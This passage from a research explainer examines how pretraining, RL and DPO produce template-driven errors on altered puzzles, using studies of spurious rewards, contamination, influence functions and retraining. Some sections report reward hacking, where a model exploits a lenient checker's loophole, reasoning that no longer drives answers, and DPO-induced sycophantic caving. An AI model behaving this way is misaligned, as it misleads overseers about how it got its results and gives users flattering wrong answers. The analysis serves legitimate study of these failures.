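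In most runs, the model settled on the format in which it had initially been most accurate, as the formula predicts, but one pair of runs shows that this isn't guaranteed. A model trained on TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times started with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, then switched to TinyGSM. A second model, trained on OpenMathInstruct1 eight times, started with a similar mixture and was also more accurate with TinyGSM, but it switched to OpenMathInstruct1 and ended up less accurate than the first model.

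At β = 0.001, an advantage of one percentage point in accuracy should multiply a format's odds by e^10, or about 22,000, so the penalty can't explain why the second model chose the worse format. The formula describes where training would end if each format's accuracy stayed fixed, but accuracy changes as the model practises a format, and a format that gains an early lead gets more practice. Whatever the exact reason, the two runs differed only in the earlier data, so the result is causal evidence that the pretraining mixture can determine which approach reinforcement learning strengthens.

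Model size also affected which format became dominant. The billion-parameter models mostly settled on prose, even when it was their least common format at the start and TinyGSM was more accurate.

A format differs somewhat from a template, because careful and careless solvers can both write Python. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can narrow a model to one approach it already had, but it doesn't test whether the narrowed model overlooks edits. The larger models also learned more than a format from the training. The one that had learned all three improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems, after training only on grade-school questions.

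### Why random rewards can raise scores

If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a model already does, it might raise test scores even when the reward contains no information about the right answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found such a case in *Spurious Rewards*. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, using GRPO with random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding a particular incorrect answer raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding only the format of the answer raised it by 13.8. The later version of the paper reports a gain of 29.1 points with correct rewards.

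The formula for π* predicts no change here, because a random reward has the same average for every response and so cancels out. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to *clipping*, a feature of GRPO that stops an update from pushing a token's probability too far at once. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token that starts at 90% reaches the lower limit at 72%, but would have to pass 108% to reach the upper one, which is impossible. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off some of the downward pushes and none of the upward ones, so the token tends to become more likely. The cuts are more even for a token that starts at 10%, whose limits are 8% and 12%, so clipping strengthens habits that the model already has.

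Qwen2.5-Math, for example, often writes code as part of its reasoning without running it. Shao and colleagues found that training with spurious rewards raised the share of responses that did this from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2, which fits the idea that the benefit depends on what a model learned earlier.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed another explanation, that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems during training. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

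Some problem endings are easy to guess, so it is important to compare results on older and newer problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, but none from the 2025 AIME or from LiveMathBench, a set released after the model. This difference is strong evidence of contamination.

To test whether contamination caused the gains, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that no corpus could contain, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that spurious rewards only help the model retrieve what it has memorised.

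The experiment supports that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more than novelty. For example, a habit of writing code might help with only one of them. New competition problems of the same kind would make a better comparison. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain came from a low starting score. When tested without the chat format, which it had never learned, the base model already did about as well before training as after.

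Later work hasn't settled the question. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) links training on random rewards to changes in how spread out the model's probabilities are. It uses training questions that it argues were new to Qwen2.5-Math, but Wu and colleagues' explanation concerns the test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that particular layers switch the model to recall.

Under both explanations, reinforcement learning draws out something the model learned earlier, either a habit of writing code or memorised answers. The difference matters for familiar-pattern errors because writing code may help with an altered problem, while a memorised answer to the original will be wrong. A researcher could distinguish the explanations by testing the same checkpoints on MATH-500 problems and altered versions of them. If random rewards raise accuracy on the originals and make the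 model give the original answers to the altered versions more often, they have strengthened recall.

### How reasoning models do on altered problems

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models directly on altered problems. The test set, ReasoningTrap, has 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. To create the mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini wrote five variants of each of 220 competition problems by adding unusual conditions. Another model, o4-mini, filtered out variants that were contradictory, unsolvable or too close to the original, and a person with mathematical expertise reviewed the rest. Of the 1,100 variants, 84 remained.

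The puzzles are variations on ten well-known ones, changed so that the answer is trivial. In one, the task is to measure exactly 3 gallons, and one of the jugs holds 3 gallons. Another is based on Fibonacci's rabbits, the usual introduction to the Fibonacci sequence, but the first pair is "permanently infertile". A reasoning model treated the pair as temporarily infertile and still produced the Fibonacci sequence.

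The team compared ordinary models with reasoning models. Four of the pairs below each consist of one model run with reasoning off and with it on. Each cell gives the accuracy of the ordinary version, then that of the reasoning version.

| | Altered AIME | Altered MATH-500 | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, off → on | 43% → 30% | 47% → 31% | 68% → 37% |
| Qwen3-235B, off → on | 43% → 21% | 54% → 23% | 65% → 38% |
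| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off → on | 51% → 47% | 36% → 32% | 73% → 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off → on | 52% → 46% | 50% → 48% | 66% → 66% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 46% → 40% | 47% → 38% | 54% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → QwQ-32B | 46% → 42% | 41% → 35% | 30% → 38% |

The reasoning version usually did worse, but many of the differences are within the margins of error, which are roughly 3 to 8 points for each score. The large gaps are for the two Qwen3 models and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles. The 80 puzzles are variations on only ten, so the results are also less certain than they would be with 80 unrelated puzzles.

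The mathematics problems have a more serious fault. The paper prints six as samples, and three of them have a wrong answer or no answer at all. One asks for every real x, other than 1, that satisfies

(x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2

and gives the answers 3 and −1. But at x = −1 the fraction is 0/0, so only 3 is right, and a model that noticed this would lose the point. Another asks for the smallest positive value of an expression and gives 1/36, although 1/84 is possible. A third asks for the least value of a sum that can get as close to its limit as you like without reaching it. Six samples are too few to estimate the error rate for all 84 problems, but errors like these penalise the most careful answers, so the mathematics scores are weak evidence that reasoning models read less carefully. The puzzle results are more convincing.

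Jang and colleagues also tried to separate misunderstanding from rigidity by counting only responses whose early reasoning reflected the changed conditions. The reasoning models mostly scored lower on this measure too. But GPT-4o-mini selected those responses by checking for steps that resembled the reference solution, so the measure depends on the same answers.

They also limited Qwen3-32B's reasoning to 2,000 tokens, which raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 30% to 51% but lowered it on the originals from 73% to 29%. This is consistent with the idea that long reasoning gives the model more time to drift back to the familiar problem, though long reasoning also helps it solve hard problems. By contrast, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on the altered MATH-500 problems rose from 26.5% at low reasoning effort to 38.5% at high effort.

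Switching reasoning on and off changes what one set of weights does, so it can't show what reinforcement learning did to those weights. A better test is to compare a model with versions of it trained further with different rewards. Jang and colleagues describe Open-Reasoner-Zero as Qwen2.5-7B trained with PPO and a right-or-wrong reward. It scored 43% on the altered AIME problems, against 51% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, but 41% against 38% on the altered MATH-500 problems. Neither difference exceeds the margins of error. The team suggests that current reinforcement learning may make rigidity worse, but acknowledges that it didn't identify which part of the training would be responsible.

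Other results also conflict with these. On Phantom Recall, o3 got far more altered puzzles right than GPT-4o did, and on CORE-100, the much newer DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched people. Long reasoning can therefore lead a model back to a template, and did in some models from early 2025, but this isn't a general effect of training models to reason.

### Right answers reached by other means

Two studies from 2026 examined what happens when a checker accepts answers that a model reached without the intended reasoning. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which a model had to find a rule for why some trains go east and others west, such as "trains with a red car go east". A lenient checker tested only whether the answer classified the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains passed. A strict checker renamed the trains first, so such a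 list failed.

The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model, changing only the checker. With the lenient checker, the model began to exploit the loophole about halfway through the 500 training steps, and the gap between its lenient and strict scores kept growing. With the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. This is causal evidence that a reward can produce a shortcut when the checker can't detect it.

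The comparison of finished models is less conclusive. Helff and colleagues found the shortcut in GPT-5 models and OLMo 3.1, but not in two earlier OLMo 3 models that had also been through RLVR, and they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. The shortcut also differs from a template, because listing the trains doesn't answer the question the model was asked. No stricter check of the answer would expose a template, since it does answer the training question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says the "only failure mode" of RLVR is solutions that pass the checker without being correct, which leaves out right answers reached by a method that will fail on the next question.

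In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes. They cut the reasoning off at different points, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. During RLVR on 40 tasks, the answer came to depend less on the written reasoning in 19 of them, though accuracy generally improved. On tasks where the reasoning mattered little by the end of training, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well.

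So a model can learn to answer correctly and write reasoning that has little effect on the answer. It may have recalled a template, or it may have worked out the answer internally. Either way, rewarding right answers after long reasoning won't necessarily teach a model to use that reasoning to check the question. Yu and colleagues repaired this with a few dozen worked examples before reinforcement learning, or by adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer.

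### When rewards bring out careful solutions

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that reinforcement learning can favour careful work. Its main task is to say whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Most of the training examples gave only the answer, but a quarter also included the running result after every bit, before the answer. A transformer can easily learn to work step by step on this task, but learning to get the answer in one step is extremely hard.

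After next-token training, the model wrote out the steps or answered at once in the same proportions as its training examples. It was right when it wrote out the steps but was guessing when it answered at once. If it always chose its most likely token, it gave the short answer and was right about half the time, even after millions of examples. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100% almost immediately, and its answers grew to full length.

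If long answers are always right and short ones are right half the time, repeatedly training a model on its own correct answers makes long answers more common. Each round throws out half the short answers, which doubles the odds of a long one. Odds that start at 1 to 3 become 2 to 3 after one round and 4 to 3 after two, at which point a long answer is more likely than a short one. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model, in which the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of how rare long solutions are. They also report the same behaviour in GPT-2 models trained to multiply and in Llama 3 8B on mathematics problems.

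The same method is much slower against a good template. In the earlier example, careful reading is right 99% of the time and the template 95%, so each round multiplies the odds of careful reading by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Starting from odds of 1 to 19, careful reading takes 72 rounds to become the more likely approach. A long solution in the parity task would need five rounds from the same odds. Tsilivis and colleagues' result shows that a rare approach can overtake a common one that fails often, but a template that is nearly always right is much harder to displace.

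The model also has to produce careful responses before a reward can strengthen them. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a training prompt that the template doesn't fit. If 5% of the model's responses to that prompt are careful, the chance that at least one of the eight is careful is 34%. If only 0.1% are, the chance is 0.8%. When none of the eight is careful, they all give the template's wrong answer and get the same reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from them. Tsilivis and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning could fail if it started too early in next-token training, even though the responses got longer.

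Whether reinforcement learning removes a template or strengthens it depends largely on the training questions. Training should remove a template that often fails on them, provided that the model sometimes responds to the question's actual wording and the reference answers are correct. If nearly all the questions are standard ones, training should leave the template in place or strengthen it. Problems collected from textbooks and competitions are probably mostly standard, which anyone with access to the training set could check. If whoever wrote the reference answer to an altered problem overlooked the change, training rewards the template on a question where it should be penalised.

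Adding altered problems can also cause the opposite error. If every familiar-looking question in training has been altered, a model can earn the full reward by always assuming a change, without checking for one. That could explain Claude Opus 4.6's errors on CORE-100, though nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its training included such questions. To reward careful reading over assuming either version, the training set needs both the original and the altered version of each problem, so that no single answer is right for both.

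## Finding the training stage and the data responsible

The formulas and experiments so far show what each stage of training can do to a model, but finding out what a stage did to a particular model requires its checkpoints and preferably its training data. The developers of Claude, Gemini and GPT don't publish these, so researchers work with open models such as OLMo, for which the Allen Institute for AI releases checkpoints, data and training recipes.

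Comparing checkpoints shows only when a behaviour appeared. Estimating which documents influenced an answer can suggest a cause within a stage, and retraining the model with known material added or removed can test that explanation.

### Running one test on every checkpoint

The obvious experiment is to run the paired test of original and altered problems on the base model and on the checkpoint after each later training stage. None of the studies described here has done this for either errors or confidence. In the closest results, Jang and colleagues found no clear difference on altered problems between Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, and Shaib and colleagues found that sentence patterns misled OLMo 2 about equally with and without post-training.

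There is a stage-by-stage study of confidence on ordinary factual questions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, gave 22,267 questions to two series of checkpoints. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, a test with many questions about obscure people, places and works. For an answer of T tokens, they defined confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

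exp[ (1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ) ]

They then counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95.

One series goes from Llama 3.1 8B to Tülu 3 through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR, and the other goes from Mistral 7B to Zephyr through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The fourth column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong | Answer length in tokens (right / wrong) |
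|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 6.5% | 0.3% (63) | 4% | 2.5 / 2.6 |
| Tülu 3, supervised | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8% | 3.1 / 3.3 |
| Tülu 3, DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 12% | 3.2 / 3.5 |
| Tülu 3, RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13% | 3.0 / 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B base | 13.0% | 0.8% (186) | 6% | 3.0 / 3.2 |
| Zephyr, supervised | 0.4% | 0.06% (13) | 14% | 9.6 / 12.5 |
| Zephyr, DPO | 15.0% | 3.0% (655) | 17% | 29.3 / 40.9 |

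The Tülu 3 figures are easier to interpret because the answers stay about three tokens long. Over the whole series, confident errors rose 13.7-fold and confident right answers rose 3.8-fold, so part of the increase in confident errors came from the model becoming more confident about everything. But the share of confident answers that were wrong also tripled, which made high confidence a less reliable sign of a right answer.

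Naming one stage as responsible is harder, because the ranking of the stages depends on the measure. Supervised fine-tuning multiplied the number of confident errors by 4.1, DPO by 2.4 and RLVR by 1.4, but DPO added the most errors (363, compared with 195 in supervised fine-tuning and 231 in RLVR). Huang and colleagues also measured the entropy of the first token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. It fell by 0.81 nats in supervised fine-tuning, 0.67 in DPO and 0.21 in RLVR, so the model became more certain at every stage.

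The Zephyr series shows how a change in style can distort this kind of comparison. The supervised model answers in sentences, and each choice of wording lowers the geometric mean even when the model gives the fact itself a high probability. As a result, confident errors seem to vanish after supervised fine-tuning and then increase fifty-fold after DPO. With a threshold of 0.80, the supervised model makes more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). First-token entropy doesn't fully solve the problem, because the first token of a sentence is often a word like "The", which reveals little about the answer. The geometric mean also overstates the probability of short answers. Three tokens at 0.95 each have a geometric mean of 0.95, but the whole answer has a probability of only 86%.

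The prompt matters too. Base models usually get a few solved examples, while post-trained models get their usual chat format, so comparing them changes both the training and the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested three post-trained models with and without the chat format. Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 637 after post-training with the chat format, and 108 after post-training without it. Removing the format therefore eliminated 85% of the increase for Llama 3 8B, compared with 49% for Mistral 7B and 66% for Qwen3-8B. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that changes in the weights, rather than the format, account for most of the overconfidence.

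The distinction is also less clear than it sounds, because post-training shapes how a model responds to the chat format. The comparison wasn't fully controlled either. According to the published prompts, the base models saw two solved examples, while the post-trained models tested without the chat format saw none. An investigator should give every checkpoint the same plain prompt, then test the later ones again in their chat format.

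The paper's totals also need some caution, since different tables list 38, 63 and 23 confident errors for the same Llama 3.1 8B base model. Post-training lowers that model's accuracy in one table and raises it in another. There are consistently more confident errors after post-training in all five model families tested, but the exact multiples may not be reliable.

### Separating the data from the objective

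Training stages differ in their data as well as their method, so either could cause a behaviour that appears between two checkpoints. If the behaviour jumps after DPO, for example, the cause could be the DPO loss, the particular preference pairs, or both together.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that they all answered correctly, then told them they were wrong. OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same through RLVR. Comparing the checkpoints alone suggests that DPO is the cause.

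The official Tülu 3 checkpoints don't fit that explanation, because their rate fell slightly at DPO. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were trained on different preference data. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to give in to a user. When Blank and colleagues used these two Qwen models to write new responses to Tülu 3's prompts and repeated the DPO stage, Tülu 3's rate more than doubled too.

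They also varied the training while keeping the OLMo 3 data. DPO on the pairs written by the two Qwen models produced a rate of 35%. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels produced a rate of 0.6%, well below the starting point. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did, while six other methods that compare preferred and rejected responses raised it at least as much. So the full increase needed both a difference between the two sets of responses and a loss that trains on that difference.

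Reading through the data would not have revealed this. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. A user corrected a fact in only 11 examples, and none of those showed a model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 examples flagged by an attribution method had little effect. A familiar-pattern error could likewise come from a slight difference across many preference pairs, for instance if the preferred responses come from a model that overlooks edits more often, but nobody has tested this.

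Reinforcement learning from the same starting point can give very different results depending on the training tasks. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often OLMo 3 checkpoints complied with harmful requests. In one test, the base model complied with 39.0% of them. Among five versions trained by reinforcement learning on different tasks, the rate ranged from 10.3% for instruction following to 55.7% for general tasks. They decline to draw a causal conclusion from the differences between OLMo 3's two main branches because the branches differ in both data and objectives.

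*The Alignment Paradox* includes an experiment that changes only the loss. The usual DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between preferred and rejected responses grows, so training keeps widening the gap. The researchers trained a post-trained Mistral 7B with repeated passes of DPO on the same data, using either this loss or a version that stops widening the gap once it is large enough. The model made 1,615 confident errors at the start. With the usual loss, it made 1,630 after one pass and 2,409 after eight, while its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. With the capped loss, it made 1,559 after eight passes. This is good evidence that the DPO loss can cause confident errors if training goes on long enough. But one pass added only 15 errors, so the loss alone doesn't explain the large jumps at the DPO stage in the released checkpoints, where the data probably mattered as well.

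### Estimating the influence of a document

Once an investigator knows the stage, they can look for the data responsible. Ideally, they would remove one document, retrain the model and see whether its answer changes. Repeating this for millions of documents would take too much computation, so researchers estimate the result with *influence functions*, a statistical technique from the 1970s. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply it to language models with as many as 52 billion weights.

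Let J(θ) be the average loss of a model with weights θ on its training set. Suppose that we give one document z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on that document. At the minimum the slope is zero:

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

As ε grows from zero, the weights have to move to keep this equation true. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

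H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where H, the *Hessian*, is the matrix of second derivatives of J. If f is some quantity that we can compute from the weights, the chain rule gives the influence of z on f:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

For the altered surgeon puzzle, we could choose

f = log p(mother) − log p(father)

so that a document with positive influence pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The last factor, ∇L(z, θ), describes how the loss on the document changes with each weight. The first factor, ∇f(θ), describes how the model's preference for "mother" changes with each weight. A document has a large influence when fitting it better moves the weights in a direction that also changes the answer.

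The Hessian measures how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values. In a model with one weight, where ∇f is 3, ∇L is −2 and the curvature H is 4, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. If the curvature is only 0.5, the same document has an influence of 12, because moving the weight raises the loss on the other documents less. Adding one copy of the document to a set of N documents changes f by about I(z)/N.

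The formula is impossible to compute exactly for a large model because it needs the inverse of the Hessian, which has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent. It describes the curvature of each weight matrix with two matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this replaces 256 trillion entries with 32 million. EK-FAC then refits the amount of curvature in each direction to recover some of the lost accuracy.

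Another problem is that the derivation assumes training reached a single lowest point. Real training stops earlier, and many settings of the weights may do equally well, so H may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced H with a related matrix and added a small constant to its curvature in every direction. The result then estimates how the finished model would change if we adjusted it to fit one document slightly better while keeping its weights and its other outputs nearly the same. It doesn't estimate the effect of leaving the document out from the start, which might have changed which skills the model learned. They checked their approximation only against the effect of this small adjustment, and considered only the weights in the MLP blocks and only the pretraining data.

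The training passages that the method rated most influential varied with the size of the model. In one test, a chatbot declined to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. For a model with 52 billion weights, they included a scene in which a lonely computer speaks with its crew and one in which a man struggles to survive in a desert. Influence was usually spread over many passages, so searching for one responsible document is likely to fail.

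A passage had substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. If that holds for riddles, a page that tells the surgeon story and then reveals that the surgeon is the mother would contribute much more to the error than a page that gives the answer first and then explains the riddle.

### Documents behind facts and documents behind methods

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to compare how models recall facts with how they solve simple mathematics problems. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 problems involving arithmetic, slopes of lines or linear equations. They then ranked 5 million passages from the pretraining data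 by their influence on each answer.

The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential passages 55% of the time for the 7-billion-weight model and 30% of the time for the larger model. The answer to a mathematics problem appeared there only 7.4% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Missing data doesn't fully explain the low figures for mathematics, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems the team found passages that contained the result of at least one step but ranked below the top 500.

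The passages that ranked highly for mathematics often showed how to do that kind of problem. Passages that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in algebra, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A passage that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Influence was mostly uncorrelated between factual questions, and between questions that looked like the mathematics problems but required no reasoning.

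Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from the corpus rather than retrieving worked answers. That is encouraging for ordinary problems, but it doesn't rule out familiar-pattern errors, because a template can also be a procedure. A model that learned the slope formula from many pages could still apply it to a question that asks for something slightly different. The team used unaltered problems of kinds that the models solved at least 80% of the time, so the study can't show when a model applies a procedure to a problem it doesn't fit.

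The two patterns suggest a way to distinguish between causes. If a model repeats a memorised answer to the surgeon puzzle, copies of that puzzle should dominate the rankings for both the original and its twin. If it has learned that short stories with a contradiction need a clever solution, other riddles should rank highly too. No one seems to have tested these predictions.

The method's main limit is coverage. Ranking every passage in the corpus for even one question takes about as much computation as pretraining, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. In a corpus of 2.5 trillion tokens, such a sample would contain one passage in a thousand. It would include about ten of the 10,000 surgeon puzzles in the earlier invented corpus, and probably none of the ten altered ones. For a specific puzzle, it makes more sense to search the corpus for passages with similar wording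 and compute influence only for those. Grosse and colleagues used this kind of filter to save computation, although it can miss passages that are related only in meaning.

Both studies also left out the data used after pretraining, even though the answers they traced came from fine-tuned models. If the checkpoints show that an error appeared during DPO, a ranking of pretraining passages can't identify the preference pairs responsible.

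### Counting phrases as a cheaper alternative

Counting phrases in the corpus requires no gradients at all. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, took phrases from questions and related phrases from their answers, then counted how often both occurred in the same document. For a question phrase a and an answer phrase b, they estimated

P(b | a) = (documents with both a and b) / (occurrences of a)

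and measured how well this predicted the probability that a language model gave to b. They used the Pythia models, which come in many sizes, and the Pile, the public corpus of about 207 billion tokens on which those models trained.

The counts predicted the models' probabilities best for trivia questions, less well for a test that mixes knowledge with reasoning, and hardly at all for translation. The relationship grew stronger with model size only for trivia. This agrees with Ruis and colleagues, who found that factual answers depended more on specific documents. In a separate check using gradients, documents with a matched pair of phrases had more influence than documents with only one of the phrases.

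For the surgeon puzzle, an investigator could count the documents that contain both "can't operate" and "my son", then check what share of them also contain "mother". This search is quick with an indexed corpus and would replace the invented figures of 10,000 and ten with real ones. But "mother" might appear for other reasons, so someone would have to read a sample of the matches. A high count would also be only correlational evidence, since a puzzle may be famous because people fall for it.

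### Training again with known documents

Researchers can test a document's effect on a model directly by retraining the model. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch. This is too expensive for larger models, but researchers can repeat just one late part of their training.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo 2 1B in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. The Allen Institute for AI had trained the model on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion with a falling learning rate, a stage called *mid-training*. The team started from the checkpoint before mid-training and repeated that stage with the official data in the official order, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents. The institute's released model served as the control because the rest of its training data was the same.

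The researchers had prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from question-and-answer sites. The documents in a pair matched in source, length and how well the model could already predict them. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data, so the only systematic difference between the two was whether the model trained on them.

The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the chosen document was new to the model and appeared once in the training data. Training on a document once raised its average log-probability by 0.0221 nats per token compared with its partner. That makes each token about 2% more likely and would make a 100-token text about nine times as likely. The chosen document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

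The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. For scientific papers, the gain was 0.023 nats per token after one copy, 0.159 after eight and 0.726 after 32. It showed no sign of levelling off, so text that appears many times in a corpus, as famous puzzles do, could have a very large effect.

Scientific papers made up 90% of the inserted text, and papers held out of training also became more likely, by 0.042 nats per token. Training on a specific paper added another 0.023. A researcher who compared the two models only on the inserted papers would have measured the total, 0.065, and overestimated the effect of training on a specific paper almost threefold. An experiment that adds altered puzzles needs held-out puzzles for the same reason, since training on a few altered ones might change how a model treats riddles in general.

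Timing had little effect on the final model. Documents inserted early in the stage caused a larger change at first, because the learning rate was higher, but at most 21% of that change remained at the end, compared with up to 82% for documents inserted late. The larger initial change and the lower retention almost cancelled out. They might not under a different learning-rate schedule, so an investigator can't assume that a puzzle's position in training never matters.

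Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the official supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. The average effect was 70% of its original size after supervised fine-tuning, 90% after DPO and 89% after RLVR, so the influence of pretraining text can survive into a finished chat model. It didn't survive equally for every document, since for individual pairs the effect after RLVR had a correlation of only 0.32 with the effect before post-training.

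The study measured the probability the model assigned to the text, not how it answered questions about it. A model can assign a riddle's text a higher probability without giving the riddle's answer to a reworded question. One exploratory comparison suggests that much of the effect is tied to the exact form of the text. When the model trained on a paper's LaTeX source (the code that produces the paper), the gain on text extracted from the PDF was about a third as large. The results also come from a single model with 1 billion weights.

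### Tracing one altered puzzle

Suppose an open chat model answers "mother" to the altered surgeon puzzle. An investigator could begin by giving each checkpoint the original and the twin with the same plain prompt, and recording

s = log p(mother) − log p(father)

If s on the twin is 3 in the base model and 5 after DPO, the base model already put 95% of the probability for these two words on "mother", and DPO raised it to 99.3%. The investigator would look for the source of the error in the pretraining data and the source of the extra confidence in the DPO stage. If s is instead −0.5 in the base model and 1.5 after DPO, "mother" went from 38% to 82% of that probability, so DPO changed the answer. Repeating DPO with the labels swapped, and running supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, would help to separate the effect of the data from that of the loss.

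If the error was already in the base model, the investigator could search the corpus for both versions of the puzzle and compute how much each matching passage influences s. The passages that shift s most towards "mother" on the twin are candidates for a retraining experiment.

That experiment can't rely on one puzzle. In about 15% of the pairs in the OLMo 2 study, the document left out of training gained more than the one included, so a single result could easily point the wrong way. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, is roughly

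n = [(1.64 + 0.84) / d]²

where d is the average difference between partners divided by its standard deviation. In the OLMo 2 study d was 0.71, which gives 13 pairs after rounding up. Effects on answers could well be weaker or more variable than effects on text, and with d = 0.3 the investigator would need about 70 pairs.

The surgeon puzzle would then be one of about 140 familiar puzzles, paired by how often they appear in the corpus and how strongly the model prefers the wrong answer on their altered twins. A coin flip would decide which puzzle in each pair has its twin added to mid-training, perhaps eight times in different wordings. If s on the twins falls more for the chosen puzzles than for their partners, the lack of altered examples helped cause the error. The investigator should use new wordings in the test questions, so that the model can't pass by recognising the text, and check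 that it still answers the original puzzles correctly.

Removing the error by training on altered examples would not show that the many copies of the original caused it. Testing that by removing the copies would mean repeating all of pretraining. It takes less compute to invent puzzles that appear nowhere in the corpus and insert the original version of each one 0, 1, 8 or 32 times. If the model gets the altered versions wrong more often as the number of copies grows, familiarity itself causes the error. Giving each of these models the same post-training would then show whether the later stages weaken that effect or make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

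## Finding recall and shortcuts inside the network

Checkpoints and retraining can show where in training a familiar-pattern error came from, but not what happens inside the network when the model answers "mother" to an altered puzzle. Information about the edit may be lost before it can affect the answer, or it may get that far and be outweighed by the familiar template. To find out which, an investigator has to read the model's internal values and then change some of them.

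### What each tool can prove

A *probe* is a small classifier that tries to read one piece of information from a model's internal vectors. Suppose we collect the residual-stream vector h at the last token of many prompts, half of them originals and half altered. A linear probe computes

σ(w · h + b)

and training picks w and b so that the result is close to 1 for altered prompts and close to 0 for originals. If the probe also works on new prompts, the vectors contain information that separates the two groups. The model may still not use that information when it answers. The probe could also be relying on something the investigator didn't intend, such as the length of the prompt.

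The *logit lens* shows how a prediction develops from layer to layer. It takes the vector x from a middle layer and converts it straight into token probabilities, which the model normally does only after the last layer:

softmax(LN(x) W)

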